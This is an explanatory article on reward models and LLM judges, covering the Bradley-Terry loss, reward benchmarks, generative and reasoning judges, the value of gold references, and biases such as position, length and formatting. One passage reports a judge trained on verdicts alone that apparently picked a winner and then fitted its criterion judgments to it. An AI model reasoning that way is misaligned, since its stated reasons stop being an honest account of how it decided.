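Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. It turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first, as Yu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2024):

probability that A is preferred to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

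Here r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference of 1.5 implies an 82% chance that a person prefers the first answer. If the annotator preferred the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, and the gradient with respect to each score is more than four times as large.

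When people disagree about a pair of answers, the best-fitting difference between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers one to the other. If nine in ten annotators prefer one answer, the difference should be ln 9, or about 2.2. If six in ten do, it should be ln 1.5, or about 0.4. A large difference therefore means that people agree on which answer is better, not necessarily that it is much better.

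### Why the scale has no pass mark

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5, 102.0 and 100.5, or −3.0 and −4.5 all give the same 82% probability and the same loss. Adding a constant to all the scores for a question also leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between questions. The loss therefore does not make a score of 2.0 mean the same thing on two questions, or set a score above which an answer counts as correct.

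The training method in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) needs a target score for each answer. Preference data contains no such scores, so the team assigned its own, giving 0.5 to the preferred answer and −0.5 to the rejected one. Zero on that scale is the midpoint between the two answers in a pair, whether both are excellent or both are wrong. The team also trained a second model on 569,000 examples rated on a fixed scale for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, but a high helpfulness rating doesn't establish that an answer is correct.

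Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, compare the reward model scores of three answers explaining Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and scores 4.48. The second wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition" but is otherwise identical, and scores 4.47. The third repeats the mistake, adds a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scores 4.66.

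If the two wrong answers are the only candidates, the reward model has to rank one above the other, and it ranks the longer one first. A gold-reference judge with "superposition" as its reference can reject both. A developer couldn't find a working pass mark for the reward model here by scoring answers that people have already marked right or wrong, because one of the wrong answers outscores the correct one and no cutoff would separate them.

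### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether the model scores a better answer above a worse one. The first widely used one was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. Each item has a question, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one, and the reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gets 50%. The questions cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some of the rejected answers have a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. The best reward models now score about 95%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

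RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors regardless of style. It has 1,327 questions in chat, code, mathematics and safety, and GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers. Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. In the three hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. One of the best reward models of 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

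*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives most questions one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 questions come from people's conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading models score roughly 20 points lower than on the original *RewardBench*. The six subjects are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u") and ties.

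The ties questions, which have several correct answers, come closest to testing for a pass mark, a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model should score all of them above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, a model trained on these scores would learn to prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than it learned to avoid "brown".

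The labels in RewardBench 2 vary in quality. A program checked whether answers followed the precise instructions, and people checked every mathematics item. For factual accuracy, two LLMs judged each answer and the team kept it if they agreed, with only spot checks by people. The labels may therefore contain mistakes common to LLM judges, which the benchmark is also used to test. The scores still predict how well a reward model picks the best of 16 answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models, but they are a much poorer guide to results in reinforcement learning.

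### From bare scores to written judgments

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, while a generative reward model writes a judgment followed by a verdict or a score. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 from largest to smallest to illustrate the possible advantage of a written judgment. One answer is a bare list in the right order, and the other is a full sentence that puts 9.11 first. A reward model that has to write out its comparison is more likely to identify 9.9 as larger than 9.11.

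Preference datasets record which answer people chose but seldom why, so they offer little for teaching a model to write good judgments. In Critic-RM, Yu and colleagues at Meta had an LLM write several critiques of each answer, each with a provisional score, and kept only the critiques whose scores agreed with the human preference. They then trained the model to write critiques and to predict a final score from the answer and its critique together, emphasizing critiques at first and score prediction later.

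A reasoning reward model learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes its reasoning, gives a verdict and receives a reward if the verdict matches the preference label, so nobody has to write an example explanation for every pair. Huang and colleagues first showed their model 707 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, chosen to be accurate, difficult and varied. They then tried two kinds of training. In one, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted reply, and it also had to rate the strength of the preference. In the other, a second model wrote reasoning for the opposite verdict, which gave the judge both good and bad examples to learn from.

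Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, save computation by having the model reason only when its first verdict is uncertain. The model first answers "A" or "B" in a single token. If it gives one letter more than about 150 times the probability of the other, it stops. Otherwise it writes a short reflection and a final verdict, which is rewarded with +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. During training, every pair appeared once with "A" filled in as the first verdict and once with "B", so the model had to learn to correct a wrong first verdict.

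A reward for the verdict alone gives no credit for sound reasoning. In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had their model judge each pair of answers several times, then matched an analysis that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict. They trained the model to prefer the first analysis, just as they trained it to prefer the better answer. To judge a new pair, the model writes eight analyses, picks the one it generated most confidently, compares the others with it and takes a vote among those it considers better.

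| Model | Training signal | Measured gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic-RM | Human preferences, and the model's own critiques that agree with them | 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and LLM judges |
| Think-J | Whether the verdict matches the preference label | 0.2 to 8.0 points over scalar models trained on the same data |
| CAMEL | +1 or −1 for the final verdict | 82.9% on average over three benchmarks, against 79.7% for the best earlier model |
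| ReflectRM | The verdict, and a preference between analyses | 3.7 points over its starting model, Qwen3-4B |

These gains are not comparable with one another because each has a different baseline. Think-J's comparison is the most informative about the form of the reward model, since its scalar and reasoning models had the same starting model and data. The gain from reasoning varied widely. With Qwen2.5-7B and one dataset, Think-J scored 85.3% on RewardBench against 77.3% for the scalar model. With Llama-3-8B and the same data, the scores were 84.1% and 83.9%, and the scalar model was 14 points better on the reasoning questions. The same experiments included two earlier methods that add critiques to a scalar model, and these beat the plain scalar model in only two of eight comparisons. Neither method was Critic-RM, but the results suggest that unfiltered critiques can add more noise than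 useful information.

CAMEL's 82.9% average, 3.2 points above the earlier model, is for a version that reflects on every pair. The version that stops when it is confident averaged 81.1%, a gain of 1.4 points, and the single-token verdict alone averaged 76.8%. Reflection helped most on RM-Bench, where it added 9.4 points, and least on RewardBench, where it added 2.3. ReflectRM's gain also depends partly on extra computation. Training accounted for 2.5 of its 3.7 points, and the eight analyses and the vote accounted for the rest. Training that rewarded only the verdict had added 0.8 points.

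Training a judge only on its final verdicts can make its reasons worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a model that writes its own criteria, compares two answers on each and then picks a winner. When they rewarded only the final verdict, the share of correct verdicts rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the share of correct judgments on single criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The model seems to have picked a winner first and then judged the criteria to match.

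To address this, the team added a second model that checked each comparison separately, seeing one criterion at a time and not the final verdict. Together with guidance from reference rubrics during training, this raised the two figures to 76.7% and 65.8%. The exact percentages are uncertain because an LLM had turned people's written feedback into the reference judgments. Since the two figures had earlier moved in opposite directions, anyone who wants to use a reward model's explanation to revise an answer should be cautious.

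Greater accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee better training. *RRC* (2026) reports that a generative reward model ranked answers much better than a scalar one trained on the same data, but that most of this advantage disappeared when its scores were used as rewards. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that reasoning judges were more accurate than judges that gave only a verdict, but that the writing models trained with them were usually worse.

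### Where reward models and prompted judges overlap

A generative reward model looks much like a prompted LLM judge. CAMEL, for example, uses a judging prompt that lists safety, accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness and helpfulness as criteria. Generative reward models differ from prompted judges only in being trained on preferences, and for some models that training now adds little.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta et al., 2025) tested Qwen3-4B as a judge on RewardBench with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points, to about 90%, without any reward training and with less than twice the computation. ReflectRM, which is trained from the same model, scored 86.7% on RewardBench. The two tests differed in details such as the order of the answers, but it looks as though letting the model reason can matter more than training it to judge. On safety,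 however, Qwen3-4B scored higher with a written rubric and no reasoning (95%) than with reasoning and no rubric (88%).

A comparison in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) shows how close the two kinds of judge have become. It includes JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs that tests correctness. The figures are percentages.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
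| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar reward model | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning reward model | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted LLM | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted LLM | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted LLM with tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

Given only a prompt, Qwen3.5-27B beat most of the trained reward models and came within 3 points of the best one on every test. The larger Qwen3.5-122B did worse, so size alone doesn't explain the result. The only proprietary judges in the comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and the best current models would probably score higher. Norman and colleagues report that a prompted Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94% on the original RewardBench, already about level with the top reward models.

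RM-Bench has become much easier for the best reward models. The hard comparisons make up a third of the average, so a model that averages 92.8% must get at least 78% of them right. The older Skywork model got 46.6% of them right. Progress on RewardBench 2 has been slower. The best score was 84.1% in 2025 and 85.0% in this comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

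Skill-RM blurs the distinction further. It gives a prompted model a set of instructions and a store of rubrics, checklists and tools, and the model opens the ones it needs for each question. Pasting all this material into the prompt lowered the average over the three benchmarks from 83.9% to 81.0%, whereas letting the model choose raised it to 86.2%. Adding references and other question-specific material to the store raised the average to 89.1%, with nearly all of the improvement on JudgeBench. Skill-RM supplies rewards like a reward model and follows a prompt like an LLM judge, and if its references have been checked, it is also a gold-reference judge.

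Scalar reward models still have the clear advantage of needing less compute. They process an answer once and output a number, while one of the reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested generated about 900 to 1,100 tokens for each comparison. But nobody can change a scalar model's criteria by rewriting a prompt.

### Preference and correctness

In a preference dataset, the "better" answer is the one somebody chose, while in a benchmark such as RM-Bench it is usually the correct one, which a program determines by running the code or checking the solution. The two labels often agree, but an annotator who misses an error may choose a wrong answer because it is clearly explained, and the reward model will learn from that choice.

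A developer can reduce this problem by building pairs whose preferred answer is always correct. The reward model then learns something about correctness, although its scores still only rank answers. What it learns may not carry over well to new questions, as the weak results of the general-purpose reward models on VerifyBench showed.

Wang and colleagues point out that mathematics and code often have answers that can be checked, while most general conversation does not. Judgments about fiction, tone, level of detail and the balance between helpfulness and caution depend on preferences, which differ between people. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between annotators on a well-known set of conversations from Anthropic. If the annotators chose independently, even a model that always predicted the majority view would match one person's label at most about three-quarters of the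 time. Their reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score, and the distribution tends to split into separate peaks when people disagree.

Many requests call for a reply that is both factually correct and well delivered. A reply to a medical question, for example, can get facts wrong, and it can also be kind or brusque. A reward model combines everything into one score, so a pleasant manner can make up for a factual mistake. Checking the facts against a reference and judging the manner separately avoids this, but requires a second judge.

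Creative writing is a clear case of a task with only preferences to learn from. Raychev and colleagues used pairs of stories that Reddit users had written in reply to the same prompt, and counted the story with more votes as the better one. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 of these pairs, agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used this model as the gold-standard scorer for the rest of the experiments. Votes also depend on when a story appeared and how many people saw it, so the dataset filters for posting time and engagement. The remaining votes still reflect what Reddit users liked, and there is no reference story to check them against.

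## The two kinds of judge on the same answers

Gold-reference judges and reward models can be compared fairly only if both grade the same answers and people decide which answers are right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions from business and finance, where correctness matters more than good writing.

Financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations (160 questions) with a full worked reference answer to each question. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023, and its reference answer gives an expense of $7,875. Each question and its reference took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench after correcting their references.

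Six models, ranging from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three people labelled each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure", counting an answer as incorrect if any step was wrong. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers that had no majority for either correct or incorrect. That left 1,036 answers to grade individually and 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

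All the models except Gemma then served as judges. They graded pairs of answers without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The researchers took the majority verdict of five runs and showed each pair in both orders, counting a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. Five reward models, the best on RewardBench at the time, scored the same pairs without a reference.

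### Agreement with the experts

The reward models' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.24 to 0.44. If correct answers came first and second equally often, the models picked the correct answer about 62% to 72% of the time, much like the general-purpose reward models on VerifyBench. METEOR, an older metric that compares an answer's words with the expert reference, had a kappa of 0.28, higher than one of the five reward models.

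The LLM judges' results depended heavily on whether they could answer the question themselves. The table gives their kappas on pairs, split by whether the experts marked the judge's own answer as correct.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
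| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with the expert's. Its own answer didn't help because the experts had marked it wrong, and a candidate answer with the same mistake would match it. The drop from 0.30 to 0.16 could be chance, but the rise to 0.83 is too large to be. Expert references also helped on questions the judges could answer, but less.

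A reference also made up for a large difference in ability when the judges graded single answers. Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with expert references, while GPT-4o had 0.47 without them. A second set of prompts, written from scratch, produced the same two figures. With expert references, GPT-4o reached 0.68, only 0.05 higher than Qwen.

The single-answer kappas are less suitable for comparing easy and hard questions. With expert references, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.59 on questions it could answer and 0.81 on those it couldn't, the opposite of what one would expect. This is probably because most of the other models also get a question right when GPT-4o does, and kappa tends to fall when nearly all the labels are the same. Pairs avoid this problem because each contains one correct and one incorrect answer.

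### Wrong references

MT-Bench normally supplies the judge with GPT-4's own solutions to its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 solutions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. One question is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but GPT-4 wrote 3 where it should have written −3, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line.

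The researchers tested how bad references affect a judge by editing the expert answers to keep their style but reach a wrong conclusion. They also tried references randomly chosen from other questions, and GPT-4o's answers that the experts had marked correct. The next table pools all five judges' kappas on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | All questions | Judge could answer | Judge couldn't answer |
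|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A subtly wrong reference was worse than no reference or an irrelevant one, because it led the judges to reject correct answers. The judges were mostly following the prompt, which described the reference as always correct. On questions the judges couldn't answer, their agreement with the experts was already poor, and a wrong reference didn't change it.

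Checked answers from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as references written by experts, and the gap of 0.08 is within the margin of error. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check model-written references instead of writing new ones. This should save time, though the checker still needs enough expertise to recognise a wrong answer. Checking also won't work for questions that no available model can answer.

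Judges sometimes accepted an answer that contradicted the wrong reference. Usually this was a mistake, such as claiming that the answer and the reference agreed. But GPT-4o was the only one of the five judges that sometimes rejected the reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o pointed out the error and, contrary to its instructions, marked Phi-4's correct answer as correct. It had also often relied on its own knowledge over the reference in the swapped-reference study.

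### Other explanations for the gap

A judge with an expert reference has more information than a reward model, so the gap between them doesn't show which type of model judges better. The first table gives the clearest evidence for the value of references, because it compares the same judge with different references. It is fairest to compare the reward models with LLM judges that also had no reference. Those judges ranged from 0.31 to 0.79 on questions they could answer and from −0.08 to 0.39 on the rest, so the reward models fall somewhere in the middle. The LLM judges were also prompted to consider only correctness, while reward models of this kind usually take no such instruction and have learned from preferences that also reflect style.

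The experts saw the references too. Their guidelines were to note any error in a reference but grade as though it were correct. Some of the agreement between the experts and the gold-reference judges therefore comes from reading the same references. Shared references can't explain all of the agreement, because GPT-4o's checked answers also improved it, and the experts hadn't graded from those.

The guidelines would matter more if many expert references were wrong. One example in the paper divides 183,160,000 by 550,750,000 and gets 33.24% instead of 33.26%, but this error is harmless because both round to 33%.

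The models' age is a more serious limitation. All five judges date from 2024, as does the best of the reward models, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. In the *Skill-RM* comparison by Chen and colleagues, that reward model was well behind the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

### Newer judges and reward models

In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models of both kinds on 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese. The tasks include recalling statutes, predicting sentences and drafting indictments, and every question has a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the judges that weren't shown the reference, at 86.9%. The best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1%. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had done so well on general benchmarks, scored only 70.9%.

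The researchers then gave the references to five prompted judges.

| Judge | No reference (%) | With reference (%) | Writing tasks, no reference (%) | Writing tasks, with reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 71.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 86.1 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 65.3 |

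All five judges improved overall with references, and Qwen3-14B with a reference almost matched Claude Opus 4.7 without one. The gains are smaller than in *No Free Labels*, perhaps partly because newer judges can answer more of the questions themselves. Two judges got worse at grading legal drafting, where good answers can differ widely, but there were only 124 legal drafting pairs, so GPT-4o's drop amounts to about four pairs. As in *No Free Labels*, the labels depend partly on the references, because the annotators used the references to write the grading criteria.

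*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) avoided this problem by using a program to compute the correct answers. Its 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, and the program drew on 45,441 records of experimental devices. Some questions are about a single paper, while others require a median or a trend across hundreds. Six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which only 20% were right.

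The judges received the response alone, the response with the material that the answering system had retrieved, or the response with the computed answer and a rule for how close the two had to be.

| Judge | Extra material | Kappa | False-accept rate (%) | False-reject rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.98 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9 | 33.2 |
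| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.56 | 11.1 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 0.67 | 10.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.09 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Computed answer | 0.62 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.11 | 58.0 | 22.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no mistakes when it had the computed answer. Without it, Opus did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that had the answer. The gap is clearer in balanced accuracy, which was 79% for Opus and 88% for Qwen3-8B. The retrieved passages barely helped Opus because a judge can't work out a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages.

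These errors also changed which system appeared best. Without the computed answers, both Qwen judges ranked first the system that looked nothing up and was right 4% of the time. No model is likely to have memorised these statistics, so this is a hard case for a reference-free judge. The size of the gap shouldn't carry over to ordinary questions.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, July 2026) found the same leniency in three languages. The researchers first tested what the judges knew about a task, then varied whether and where a reference appeared in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human labels on a subset showed that the changes were generally for the better. The 85% is the largest effect they found, so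 it is a poor guide to how often a reference changes a verdict in general.

### The argument that a judge must know or be given the answer

These results support the argument that a reward model can't replace a gold reference on questions it couldn't answer itself. The argument assumes that judging whether an answer is correct requires knowing the correct answer, that a gold reference supplies that knowledge, and that preference training supplies only part of it.

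Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the first premise into a formula. They assume that a reference-free judge works out its own answer and accepts a candidate only if the two match. Let c be the share of questions that the judge solves and k the number of possible answers. The judge then accepts a share c of correct answers. It accepts a wrong answer only when its own answer is wrong in the same way, which happens (1 − c)/(k − 1) of the time if its errors are spread evenly. Its balanced accuracy is therefore:

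balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions would accept 60% of correct answers and 13% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73%. If it solved 25%, the same as guessing, its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its verdicts would be worthless. Models often make the same mistakes, so these balanced accuracies are better read as upper limits.

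For judges that give scores, the equivalent measure is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of a set of five-option research mathematics questions, which puts its limit at 0.54, and it reached 0.49. On factual questions it solved 57%, for a limit of 0.78, and reached 0.74. But Claude Haiku exceeded its limit of 0.69 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, reaching 0.79.

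The strongest evidence for the second premise is that judges given a reference can accurately grade answers to questions they had themselves got wrong. *No Free Labels* reports this result, which Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had already noticed in *Reference-Guided Verdict*. It holds only if the reference is right and the question has essentially one answer.

Summaries don't meet that last condition. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), judges looked for errors in news summaries. Judges given a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.55, no better than the 0.57 of judges who saw only the summary under review. Giving judges the original article improved their precision, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain, perhaps because the judges mistook harmless differences for errors. A judge of summaries therefore needs the article,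 though a reference did help on questions with a single answer.

Evidence for the third premise is more indirect, because a reward model also keeps some of the knowledge of the LLM it started from. *LegalRewardBench* allows a rough estimate of what preference training adds. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% as a prompted judge, and the Skywork reward model built on it scored 2.4 points higher, at 78.1%. By comparison, giving Qwen3-14B a reference added 8.3 points. The two Qwen models differ in size, which makes the comparison less exact. The reward model also learned from general preferences instead of legal ones, so better training data might narrow the gap. A model can learn from preference data which kinds of answer tend to be right, but the data can't contain the answer to every new question.

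### When checking is easier than solving

The first premise is too strong, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Multiplying 89 by 97 takes much less work than factoring 8,633. Chen and colleagues accept this and restrict their formula to questions with a single answer and no outside evidence or rubric. They note that a judge can sometimes reject an answer because its units are wrong or because one step of a proof fails. Claude Haiku's result on GPQA may be an example, since seeing a candidate's reasoning could have helped it reach answers that it couldn't find alone. Chen and colleagues also suggest that it may have gained by recognising which questions were easy, because the GPQA score compares answers to different questions.

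In *No Free Labels*, checking seems to have helped only a little. On questions they couldn't answer, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were better than chance at picking the correct answer from a pair, with kappas of 0.30 and 0.39. But when the five judges graded single answers to such questions, none had a kappa above 0.18. Having two answers to compare probably helps, because a disagreement between them shows the judge where to look for an error. The judges were also older models that did little reasoning by current standards.

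The solar-cell study gives a better idea of what a current model can do. Claude Opus 5.5 is very unlikely to have known most of the statistics in question, yet without a reference it accepted 69% of the correct answers and only 11% of the wrong ones, so it must have been using other clues. Those clues failed on questions about trends and comparisons between materials, where its kappa was no higher than 0.09.

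One of the six systems answered by writing database queries, which let Han and colleagues measure how much checking the work helps. When Opus saw only the answers, it accepted 47% of the wrong ones. When it also saw the queries and their results, it accepted 26%, because it caught errors such as computing a mean instead of a median. When it was given the computed answer, it accepted 0.8%. Checking the work therefore removed almost half of the false accepts, but was far less reliable than having the answer.

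So a judge needs to know the answer, be given it, or have a way to check responses without it. A developer can test whether a reference-free judge meets this condition by writing references for a sample of the questions and comparing its verdicts with and without them, as Kranti and Vajjala recommend. The judge's published benchmark score is a poor substitute for this test. Claude Sonnet got 84% of GPQA questions right when Chen and colleagues counted only those it finished within its token limit, but 63% when they counted unfinished answers as wrong.

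## Biases and errors that affect LLM judges

A judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct may rely on features unrelated to correctness, such as length or layout. A judge is biased if such a feature changes its verdicts. To test for a bias, researchers change only that feature and see whether the verdicts change.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran tests of this kind on five judges from 2024 and 2025. Most of the test pairs contain two answers of equal merit, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it prefers the other answer. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the judge always prefers the answer with the feature.

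| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose | Prefers a complete answer to a cut one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100 |

### Order of the answers

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Soumik tested for it by putting the same text in both positions, and no judge scored above 0.04. But this is an easy test, because a judge can detect the match and declare a tie.

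Norman and colleagues showed judges real pairs of answers from MT-Bench, with each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time, so they measured bias as the distance from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B, which means Qwen3-8B favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had almost no bias in Soumik's test with identical answers, scored 0.125.

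Newer models aren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning for some models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so these two may do better in normal use.

A low average position bias can also hide unstable verdicts, because a bias towards the first answer in some pairs can cancel out a bias towards the second in others. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped, avoids this problem. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

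A judge that grades one answer at a time can't be biased by the order of the answers, with or without a reference, and neither can a scalar reward model. A generative reward model that compares two answers can be as sensitive to their order as any prompted judge. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt template, so their results don't show whether a reference would make pairwise verdicts less sensitive to order.

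### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Soumik had a model expand answers from about 64 words to about 178 without adding facts. Three of the five judges preferred the padded versions. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones, but only by a net six pairs out of 50 (a score of −0.12).

Preferring longer answers is reasonable when the extra text is useful, so Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. Every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. All five could therefore detect missing content, but three also rewarded padding.

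Norman and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that length bias is now a much smaller concern. They found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 in their study and a bias score of +0.44 in Soumik's. Real answers differ in many ways besides length, so a correlation across them can't isolate the effect of length. Soumik's pairs are more direct evidence, although a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the padding.

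Answer length should affect a judge less when it only has to match a final answer to a reference, though confirming this would require a test with padded answers. Reward models can have a length bias, as the RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat showed.

### Style and formatting

Style bias is a preference based on how an answer looks or sounds. Soumik tested for it by showing judges the same content in Markdown, with headings and bullet points, and in plain prose, in both orders. Style bias was the largest bias in every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, which had a slightly larger length bias.

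Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't always a mistake. Soumik and a volunteer each looked at 30 of the pairs, and together they chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that most of the judges overvalue formatting, though two annotators are too few to say by how much.

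Claude Sonnet 4 preferred Markdown in every mathematics and factual pair but had no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and lists are more useful in technical answers, so some of this preference may be justified.

A developer can remove formatting before the judge sees the answers, as Soumik recommends. This works well if only the content matters. If readers will see the formatting, a separate check can assess it.

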